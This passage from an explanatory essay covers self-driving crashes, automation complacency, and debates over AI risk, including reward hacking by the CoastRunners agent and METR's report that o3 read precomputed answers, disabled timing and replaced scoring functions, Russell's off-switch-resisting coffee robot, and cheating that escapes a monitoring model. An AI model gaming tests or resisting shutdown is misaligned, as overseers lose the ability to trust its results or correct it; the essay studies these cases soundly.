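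The software never identified the truck, and Tesla had not designed it to. Its emergency braking was built to detect vehicles ahead in the same lane, and none of the carmakers that regulators asked said their own systems could brake for crossing traffic. Tesla told owners in the manual to use the steering feature only on highways with entry and exit ramps, but this road had side turnings. The car could detect the type of road, but Tesla still let drivers turn on Autopilot there.

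The manual also told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds. It showed him a visual warning seven times and sounded a chime six times, and each time he did enough to keep it running. The system required only the weight of a hand on the wheel, which the NTSB pointed out is weak evidence of where a driver is looking.

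The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also blamed Autopilot's design for allowing him to disengage from driving for so long. Overreliance means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, and it is understandable here. The car had handled everything else on the trip, including seven vehicles ahead of it, so the driver would have had no sign from that experience that it could not detect a truck coming from the side.

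### Tempe, March 2018

The second car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental self-driving system and was testing on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk.

The car's sensors had picked her up 5.6 seconds earlier. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

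| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
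| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer round; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Hold ends; alarm sounds; car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Driver takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors worked, but the software failed to predict where the object they had detected would go. Every time the object's label changed, the software discarded its history and treated it as new. Without that history, the software couldn't tell which way the object was moving, so it assumed the object was stationary or would behave as its type usually did, which for a vehicle or bicycle meant following the lane. The designers had also made no provision for jaywalkers. A much simpler program that tracked the object's steady movement from left to right, without classifying it,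 might well have predicted the collision. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed.

Uber's engineers knew that their system raised false alarms, and they did not want the car to brake hard unnecessarily. So when the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when this delay began. If hard braking could still prevent the crash after the delay, the car would brake hard. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Uber made the human driver responsible for emergencies because it knew the system was unreliable.

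Records showed that the human driver had streamed a television show on her phone for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She once looked down for 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened a lap later. Before the crash, she looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

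The safety driver had done the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo's system was less ambitious than Uber's, but it would probably have saved the pedestrian. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, the car missed her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got a similar result when it repeated the scene on a track with a dummy and a bicycle.

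The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety practices, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. It called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people become less watchful while supervising a machine that usually works.

### Why people make poor supervisors

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist at University College London, had described the problem 35 years before. It was mainly about chemical plants and similar facilities, where engineers regarded human operators as unreliable and automated as much of their work as they could. This left the operators with the tasks that the engineers did not know how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine. Bainbridge thought no one could do the watching properly, because experiments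 going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

Taking over is also hard. Skills fade without practice, and operators are likely to have to take over in unusual situations that require more skill than average. They also need to know what has been going on. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas the driver in Tempe had about one second. She suggested, as perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training because their operators so seldom have to step in.

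The half-hour limit does not fully explain the Tempe crash, because the driver started her show before her attention had time to fade. She seems instead to have already believed that the car did not need her. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls such overreliance "misuse". It calls the opposite error "disuse", in which people ignore a system, often because it has raised too many false alarms. It uses "abuse" for automating a job without due regard for the effects on the people who remain. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, and in guarding against them they came to depend on the driver, even though the company had made it easy for her to stop paying attention.

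Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people catch an automatic system's failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction it missed. For some people the system's reliability stayed the same, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system were catching substantially fewer of its failures than the others were.

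*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had described the design in more detail. The study had 24 participants, and each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation caught 14 of them (87.5%) at high reliability and 9 (56.25%) at low reliability. After the fourth block, participants whose automation varied in reliability were detecting more than 80% of its failures. Detection stayed low in the group whose automation had constant reliability. When the researchers shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, that group improved but did not catch up.

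Within the steady group, high or low reliability made no significant difference, so the experiment shows that people stop checking a consistent machine, even if it isn't very reliable. The NTSB went further and wrote that the better the automation, the more complacent its operator is likely to become. For that it relied on other research, which found that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Participants also monitored the gauges very well when that was their only task. This result may not carry over to drivers, because the participants had at least two failures to catch every ten minutes, while a driver may wait months for one and be strongly tempted to find a second task.

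Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had employees try an early driver-assistance system for highways and told them to keep watching the road. Cameras recorded some of them napping or putting on make-up. The project gave up on driver assistance and concentrated on cars that would need no driver.

### How a better machine can do more harm

As a system improves, its errors become rarer, but people catch a smaller share of them. In the table below, the number of uncaught errors is 1,000 decisions times the error rate times the share of errors missed. The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern the crash investigators described.

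| Error rate | Share of errors missed | Uncaught errors per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 10 |
| 5% | 40% | 20 |
| 2% | 70% | 14 |
| 0.2% | 95% | about 2 |

Going from the first row to the second, the machine makes a quarter as many errors, but its supervisor misses eight times the share, so twice as many get through. This can't go on for ever, because nobody can miss more than 100% of the errors. Once the error rate falls below 1%, fewer than 10 errors per 1,000 get through even if the supervisor is asleep, which is better than the first machine managed with an alert one. Harm can therefore rise before it falls, and the worst machine to share a road with may be a fairly good one. (Growing use, which the table leaves out, can keep total harm rising for longer.)

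In Tempe, Uber's car drove well enough that its driver stopped watching the road, but it still needed her attention. She would have kept watching if it had wandered out of its lane every minute. The argument that error-prone machines are harmless holds only for the machines at the top of the table, which make mistakes so often that people keep watching them. Likewise, a lawyer is more likely to stop checking a chatbot's citations carefully when few of them are wrong.

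The car that killed Herzberg had no aims that conflicted with anyone's, so her death is not evidence against what the sceptics of 2014 said about loss of control.

### Promises, regulators and Waymo's record

Enthusiasts expected self-driving cars too soon. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened on time. In November 2019 several manufacturers were promising cars that would not need constant supervision, but the NTSB noted that nobody was yet selling one in the United States. Brooks's forecast that driverless taxis would spread much more slowly than the industry claimed was more accurate.

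Regulators took years to settle on what was wrong with Autopilot. After the Williston crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, investigated 43,781 Teslas and found no defect. Its test cars had avoided most rear-end collisions but failed with crossing traffic, which their makers had not designed them to handle. The NTSB, investigating the same crash, considered how drivers would predictably use such a system and recommended that carmakers prevent it from working on roads it was not designed for. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on drivers' attention. The following April NHTSA reached a view similar to the NTSB's, concluding that the original checks had been too weak for what Autopilot allowed drivers to do and that foreseeable misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

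Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver, so they are at the bottom of the table, where almost everything depends on the error rate. By the end of June 2026 they had driven about 271 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares them with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 82% fewer that set off an airbag. It also reports 841 fewer crashes with any injury, an 82% reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

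The percentages for airbags and injuries are based on many crashes, but the 95% is based on very few. A reduction of 55 serious crashes means that Waymo had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Deaths are even rarer. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected with human drivers over that distance, so the data cannot yet show by how much Waymo reduces deaths, if it does. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also noted that catastrophic crashes are rare and that the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The average human driver is also a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting.

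Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large effect. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identified Austin as the exception.

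This evidence is enough to support the optimists' main claim, that software can drive a car with far fewer injuries than people cause, on the streets where Waymo operates. Anyone who took the Tempe crash as proof that it never would was mistaken. The software does this without anything like the general competence that Brooks thought a person needs for the same task. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026.

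The sceptics' point about brittleness has held up better than their doubts about ordinary driving. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that in November 2026 California regulators called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Cones and temporary lanes would be expected to cause problems for a car that relies on a prepared map. Every car in the fleet may have the same problem because they all run the same software, whereas one bad human driver makes only one car dangerous. Waymo's crash statistics gave little warning because the company had based its human benchmarks on surface-street driving.

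## The boat-race agent and whether a clever machine can make a stupid mistake

Uber's software failed at the task its engineers had given it. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to do the wrong task, and it did that task extremely well.

The program played CoastRunners, a computer game in which most people understand the aim to be finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. OpenAI's researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. But CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course.

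In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, but its score was on average 20% higher than human players' scores.

The agent steered well enough to hit three targets on schedule, though anyone who watched the boat without seeing the scoreboard would conclude that it couldn't steer. More training would probably have made it better at circling. This behavior is called specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated measure of a task while defeating its purpose. The boat agent was good at the task its designers had set, unlike the classifiers that mistook a stickered stop sign for a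 speed limit sign.

DeepMind (2020) explained the loop by the kind of reward the agent received. The points for targets acted as a "shaping" reward, a payment for steps on the way to the real goal, and such payments can change which behaviour is best. They are safe if the payment for moving from position *s* to position *s′* has the form

$$F(s,s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ could be, for example, the distance a boat has covered along the course. (This leaves out discounting, which makes later rewards count for less.) A boat that makes *n* moves and ends up where it started then collects

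$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\left[\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\right]=\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)=0,$$

because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. The targets in CoastRunners paid in full on every lap, so circling beat racing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who later disagreed about whether to worry about AI, had proved with a colleague in 1999 that payments of the safe form leave the best behaviour unchanged. The mathematics for avoiding this mistake was 17 years old when OpenAI's researchers took the game's score as they found it.

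OpenAI called the result harmless and amusing in a video game, but saw a general problem in it. Designers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. Dario Amodei, who wrote up the boat race with Jack Clark, had already made the case for studying such failures that June in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper describes an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess. The robot might disable its own vision, cover the mess with something it can't see through, or hide from people who would tell it about new messes.

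Amodei and colleagues thought that debates about superintelligence tended to become too speculative, and they kept to practical problems. But they drew the opposite conclusion to the sceptics, suggesting that an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can game its reward in a dangerous way, which might explain why so few people had studied the problem. On that view, a silly result in a video game is an early case of something that gets worse as agents become more capable.

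### Too clever to blunder

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thought such worries made no sense if the machine was supposed to be brilliant. He made this argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which he adapted for Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He called the standard stories "self-refuting", including one in which a machine floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam, and another in which it puts everybody on a dopamine drip because someone asked it to maximise happiness. Like LeCun, he doubted that engineers able to build an all-powerful machine would give it control of the world without testing it. He argued that the machine would also have to be clever enough to rewire brains and yet make elementary mistakes about what people had asked it to do.

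To take over the world, a machine would have to persuade, deceive and outguess people, which depends on working out what they mean from context. A machine that couldn't tell that "make people happy" rules out drugging them all would be hopeless at that. So the disaster requires the same ability whose absence is supposed to cause it. Pinker sees weighing conflicting goals and reading a speaker's intentions as part of intelligence, not as extras that engineers might forget to add.

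He also made the more familiar complaint about the programs of the day, citing one that had captioned a picture of an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. That was wrong, because DeepMind had openly pursued that aim since 2010.

Pinker therefore had separate reasons not to fear stupid machines and brilliant ones. He said less about the machines in between, which are good enough for people to give them real work but don't reliably do what people meant. For those, he trusted engineers to test their products.

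Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and LeCun, then at Facebook, offered a different reassurance in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that people wrongly connect intelligence with a wish to dominate because the two evolved together in primates. Intelligence, like horns, helps an animal survive but does not create a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. In their view, AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need for a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

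Zador and LeCun expected people to turn AI into weapons and thought it could disrupt much of the economy. They claimed only that machines would not take over by accident.

### What a machine understands and what it aims at

Yampolskiy's reply, that a machine can understand an order without aiming to carry it out, is an instance of Bostrom's more general orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. A tobacco company's chemist, for example, can understand a health minister's wishes in detail without working to fulfil them.

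Pinker accepts the thesis. In a debate with Russell that the Future of Life Institute published in June 2020, he called it a "fancy-schmancy" name for the philosopher David Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence, and he used it to argue that a clever machine need not want power. But this conflicts with his other argument, because if intelligence is separate from goals, it cannot guarantee that a machine wants what its users meant. Russell objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as people wish the machine would. An intelligent machine would then be safe by definition, but engineers would still have to find out how to build one.

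Pinker's best reply was that the frightening stories all give the machine a single goal, and nobody builds things that way. A car, for example, has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell answered that a list of goals still produces one ranking of possible futures, and any list will leave things out. Nobody listing human values would include the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

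Things people value can also suffer badly if a designer leaves them out of a machine's goal. Suppose a machine has 10 units of some resource to divide between *x*, which its goal includes, and *y*, which it doesn't. If more *x* always scores higher, the machine puts all 10 units into *x*, however much people value *y*. Adding a thousand more items to the goal protects those items, but anything still left out is as unprotected as *y* was.

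They also disagreed about testing. Pinker wanted engineers to "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control of anything. Russell pointed to Intel's Pentium chip, which went on sale with an arithmetic fault that billions of test calculations had failed to reveal. Testing a very capable machine would be far harder than checking arithmetic, because the test would have to cover everything the machine might do in the world.

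Pinker reasonably replied that the same complexity that makes failures hard to foresee would also hinder the machine. It can't calculate how people will react to it, and it can learn about the physical world only as fast as experiments allow. This is a reason to doubt stories in which a takeover works flawlessly at the first attempt, but it is much less reassuring about a machine that only has to do damage.

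Russell's and Pinker's forecasts were closer than one would expect from their argument. Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings. Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. They mainly disagreed about whether discussing strange failures is part of preventing them, as Russell thought, or takes clever people away from climate change and other known dangers, as Pinker thought.

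### The coffee robot

Russell replied to Zador and LeCun that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. He made this argument under LeCun's Facebook post about their article, in a discussion preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine reason to keep itself running.

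In Russell's toy example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance of switching it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Let *R* be the reward for the coffee, *p* the chance that the person switches the robot off, and *c* a penalty the designers attach to pressing the button. The robot expects (1 − *p*)*R* if it leaves the button alone and *R* − *c* if it presses. It does better by pressing whenever

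$$pR > c.$$

Without a penalty, *c* is zero and any chance of being switched off is enough. No hatred or desire for power comes into it.

LeCun replied that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, just as carmakers would be to leave out brakes, and rather incompetent not to include a way of adding new ones later. He also argued that any machine can be physically attacked, and that people could build a second machine solely to stop the first. He thought the second machine would always win if the two had similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists.

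LeCun is right about the toy example, since a penalty larger than *pR* stops the robot from pressing the button, but that penalty covers only the button. Zador, who was trying to show that killing people would be a poor strategy, suggested that an all-powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that designers also need to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. The robot would incur no penalty for the force field unless somebody had thought of it beforehand. LeCun's point about the coffee works for errands, but not for jobs without an end, such as keeping a power grid running.

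Pinker's examples from 2020 have the same problem. He noted that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in a toilet, but an iPhone doesn't plan towards any goal. He also noted that a bee dies when it stings to defend the colony. That fits Russell's argument quite well, because Russell holds that survival matters to a machine only as a means to its goal, and the bee defends the colony better by dying.

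The exchange turned to Facebook itself. LeCun wrote that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell seized on this, because Facebook must have stopped for the reason that clicks were the wrong objective, and it had put that objective into a system that reached billions of people. (When he retold the story in 2020, Russell had LeCun admit that the objective was incorrect. In the thread, Russell supplied that answer himself.)

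The example weakens LeCun's claim that only very stupid people would give a powerful system a bad objective, because able engineers at his own company, Facebook, did so. It also supports his claim that people can correct such mistakes, since Facebook changed the objective and the software did nothing to prevent it. Nobody in 2019 knew whether a more capable system would be as easy to correct, and Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, thought this was roughly where the two sides disagreed. He guessed that a 99.9% chance of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

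### How far machines have goals at all

Russell's robot works out the best possible plan and follows it. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, asked in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) whether real systems would do anything like this. She takes the risk seriously, and her objections are harder to answer than Pinker's.

She points out that always choosing the best action for a fixed goal takes more computation than any physical system can do. Every real system is therefore at best a "pseudo-agent", somewhere on a range from a thermostat to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. A system made of many reflexes such as "if in the hallway, move north" might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. It would have no reason to disable anybody, because it doesn't search for plans.

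She adds that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. If single-minded machines are dangerous, they will also cause smaller problems for their buyers, who may prefer something tamer. She describes a world where an AI system behaves "like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable", making strategies and forecasts but not planning to seize anything.

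Grace also described what people might see if she was right. In one scenario, most demand would be for systems like the chatbots and image generators of 2022, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Instead, by 2026 companies were competing to sell agents that pursue a goal for hours. This doesn't refute her larger claim, because an agent can work hard on a task without caring about anything beyond it, and Russell's argument applies only to a system that searches widely enough to find the off switch.

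### What o3 answered

The debate over whether a machine could understand its users and still cheat them was hypothetical until language models could answer questions about their plans. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, supplied the evidence in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It had been giving models programming and AI research tasks, and OpenAI's o3 kept earning impossibly high scores.

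In one task, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and returned it. It also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure the true running time, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

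METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR contrasted this with CoastRunners, where the agent had no general knowledge of what the boats and targets represented and so could not have known that it was missing the point. A lack of understanding could explain the boat agent's behavior in 2016, but it doesn't explain o3's.

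METR tried four additions to the prompt on another task, running each 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR knew of only one case of similar cheating by the people who had done its tasks for comparison, even though they were paid for good scores. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

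The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one research task. It was more than 43 times as common on the research tasks as on the larger set, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function in the research tasks. These figures may be too low, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

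The ten answers can be read in other ways. On some tasks o3 reliably answered that its cheating *was* what the user wanted. METR also acknowledged that a model might treat a test as a game in which finding loopholes is fair. And because o3 gave its answers afterwards, they don't prove that it made the same judgement while planning. But METR and OpenAI checked a sample of o3's private reasoning and found that o3 discussed the cheats there in much the same terms as in its output.

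This refutes Pinker's argument in its general form. He held that reading a user's intentions is part of intelligence, and o3 could read them, but it did something else because training had rewarded high scores. The evidence doesn't support the reply that a far more intelligent machine would behave better. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, though it had not measured this across models. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how their test was scored.

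The result weakens Zador and LeCun's argument much less. Faking a test score is very different from resisting shutdown, and METR judged the behaviour it saw to be fairly benign. The cheats were crude, o3 described them openly, and the resulting programs usually failed in ways that anyone would notice. Many of the attempts to cheat also failed. In one group of tasks, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist.

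METR was more worried about the obvious remedy, which is to use a second model to catch cheating and penalise whatever it catches. Training will then also reward cheating that the second model misses. METR advised people to look harder for cheating if the blatant cases disappeared.

### The hot mess

Another argument, almost the reverse of Pinker's, is that clever machines may be too scattered to pursue any goal to the end, including a bad one. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google, called this the "hot mess" theory of intelligence, which holds that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of one consistent goal. He argued that fears of a takeover assume machines that are "supercoherent" as well as superintelligent. Humans, the cleverest animals, often change their minds and sabotage their own plans.

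He tested the idea on 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. In each category, entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study and acknowledged that the raters disagreed widely about coherence and may simply have found the plans of smarter creatures harder to follow. He also noted that something can become less coherent and more effective at once, because its effectiveness is roughly its total ability times the share of that ability it applies coherently. In a made-up example, an ability of 10 with 80% applied coherently gives an effectiveness of 8, while an ability of 100 with 30% applied coherently gives 30. Similarly, humans are much less coherent than sea anemones, but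 this has not made them less dangerous to other species.

Three years later he and four colleagues measured something more definite. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same question many times and split their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence. Suppose the right answer is 100 and each of three models tries four times:

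| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 99, 103, 99, 103 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

The model in the top row is consistently wrong, as a machine with a bad goal would be. The one below it is just as wrong on average but in no consistent direction. (For multiple-choice questions the researchers used a version of the split that works with probabilities.)

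The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The clearest finding was that the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more of its error came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also markedly more incoherent than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy, so the effect wasn't just due to hard questions taking longer.

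The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as consistent as those of smaller models or somewhat less so, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

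Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody chose. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

A critical reply, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), objected that this measure has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. For example, the model in the bottom row of the table is far more accurate than the other two, but by the paper's measure it is much more incoherent than the one that always answers 110. A superhuman machine that almost never failed could score as highly incoherent if its few failures were scattered. One of the researchers accepted part of the criticism, and the researchers revised their summary to make clear that they were measuring the make-up of errors,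 not their number.

The choice of tasks also limits the finding. Measuring bias requires a known right answer, so the researchers used tasks with well-defined goals, and they believed that none of these tasks rewarded the wrong thing to any important degree. The boat in the lagoon went for the same three targets every time, so its error would have been almost entirely bias. Hägele and colleagues worry that where the training objective is badly specified, this kind of bias will come to dominate as models improve. They think their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important.

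### Accidents and takeovers

If failures are mostly scattered, accidents become harder to prevent in one respect. An engineer who finds a consistent error can fix it once. A scattered one may not show up in testing at all. If a system does something disastrous in one run out of 1,000, the chance that 500 test runs all go well is

$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61,$$

so the testers would more likely than not approve it. Running a model several times and averaging the answers reduces the scatter, and Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. But nobody can average several attempts at closing a valve.

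Incoherence is an obstacle to a takeover. A machine that drifts at each step is less likely to complete a fifty-step plan, and copies that have different goals will have trouble coordinating. Sohl-Dickstein adds that an incoherent machine gives plenty of warning because its faults are visible at every stage, whereas a coherent one might seem cooperative until it turned on people. He proposed watching for intelligence and coherence to start rising together, which he would take as a danger sign.

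The obstacle is smaller than the 2026 results might suggest, because they compare separate runs. A model could do its job properly in 99 runs out of 100 and, in the other one, work steadily and competently at something harmful. Nearly all of its error would count as variance, even though the bad run was coherent throughout. The researcher who replied to the critics described consistency within a single run as a separate property that the study had not measured. This property matters most for a takeover, and AI companies are working hard to improve it because customers have little use for an agent that loses track of its task halfway through a day's work.

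## Simple questions that language models failed, 2019 to 2026

Pinker's evidence about the programs of his day was a caption that described a crashing plane as being on the tarmac. From 2019, sceptics had many more such mistakes to cite, because large language models would respond to anything people typed. These models learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. Anyone with access could find a silly answer in minutes and publish it as proof of what the technology couldn't do.

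### The model OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. One of GPT-2's sample texts was a news story about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns with four horns in the Andes. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

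Researchers made fun of the decision. Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University joked on Twitter that his lab had made a breakthrough that might fall into the wrong hands, so it would publish only its regular papers. Other critics complained that OpenAI was chasing publicity, or that outsiders couldn't check claims about a model they couldn't use.

OpenAI released the full model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. The mockers were right about GPT-2, but its writing about underwater fires was a poor reason to think it harmless, because a spammer who generates twenty fake reviews can delete the three that make no sense. A better reason was that spam was already cheap to write. Criminals did use later models, which wrote better, and Bengio and colleagues documented the resulting fraud.

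### The octopus and the bear

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the doubts a theoretical basis in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They defined meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of things that speakers use them to get across. To understand an expression *e* is to work out the intent *i* behind it. A model that trains on text alone sees plenty of *E* and nothing of *I*, so Bender and Koller argued that it has no way to learn *M*.

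Bender and Koller illustrated this with two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages, though it has never seen anything on land. Then it cuts the cable and poses as one of the islanders. Small talk goes well until a bear chases the other islander, who has some sticks and asks how to defend herself with them. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it has nothing useful to send. When Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, the model produced no useful advice either. GPT-2 also failed to complete "three plus five equals".

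Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can add three and five. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's definition, since they could reply that the advice only reshuffles what people have written about bears. They allowed from the start that the octopus would cope whenever a new message resembled old ones. But much of what people ask resembles something already written, so the argument is little help in predicting which questions a model will get wrong. The testable part was the suggestion that such a system would be useless in an emergency, and it has held up poorly. Companies also now train models on images and people's judgements of the answers as well as text, so the leading systems are no longer quite the kind that the paper was about.

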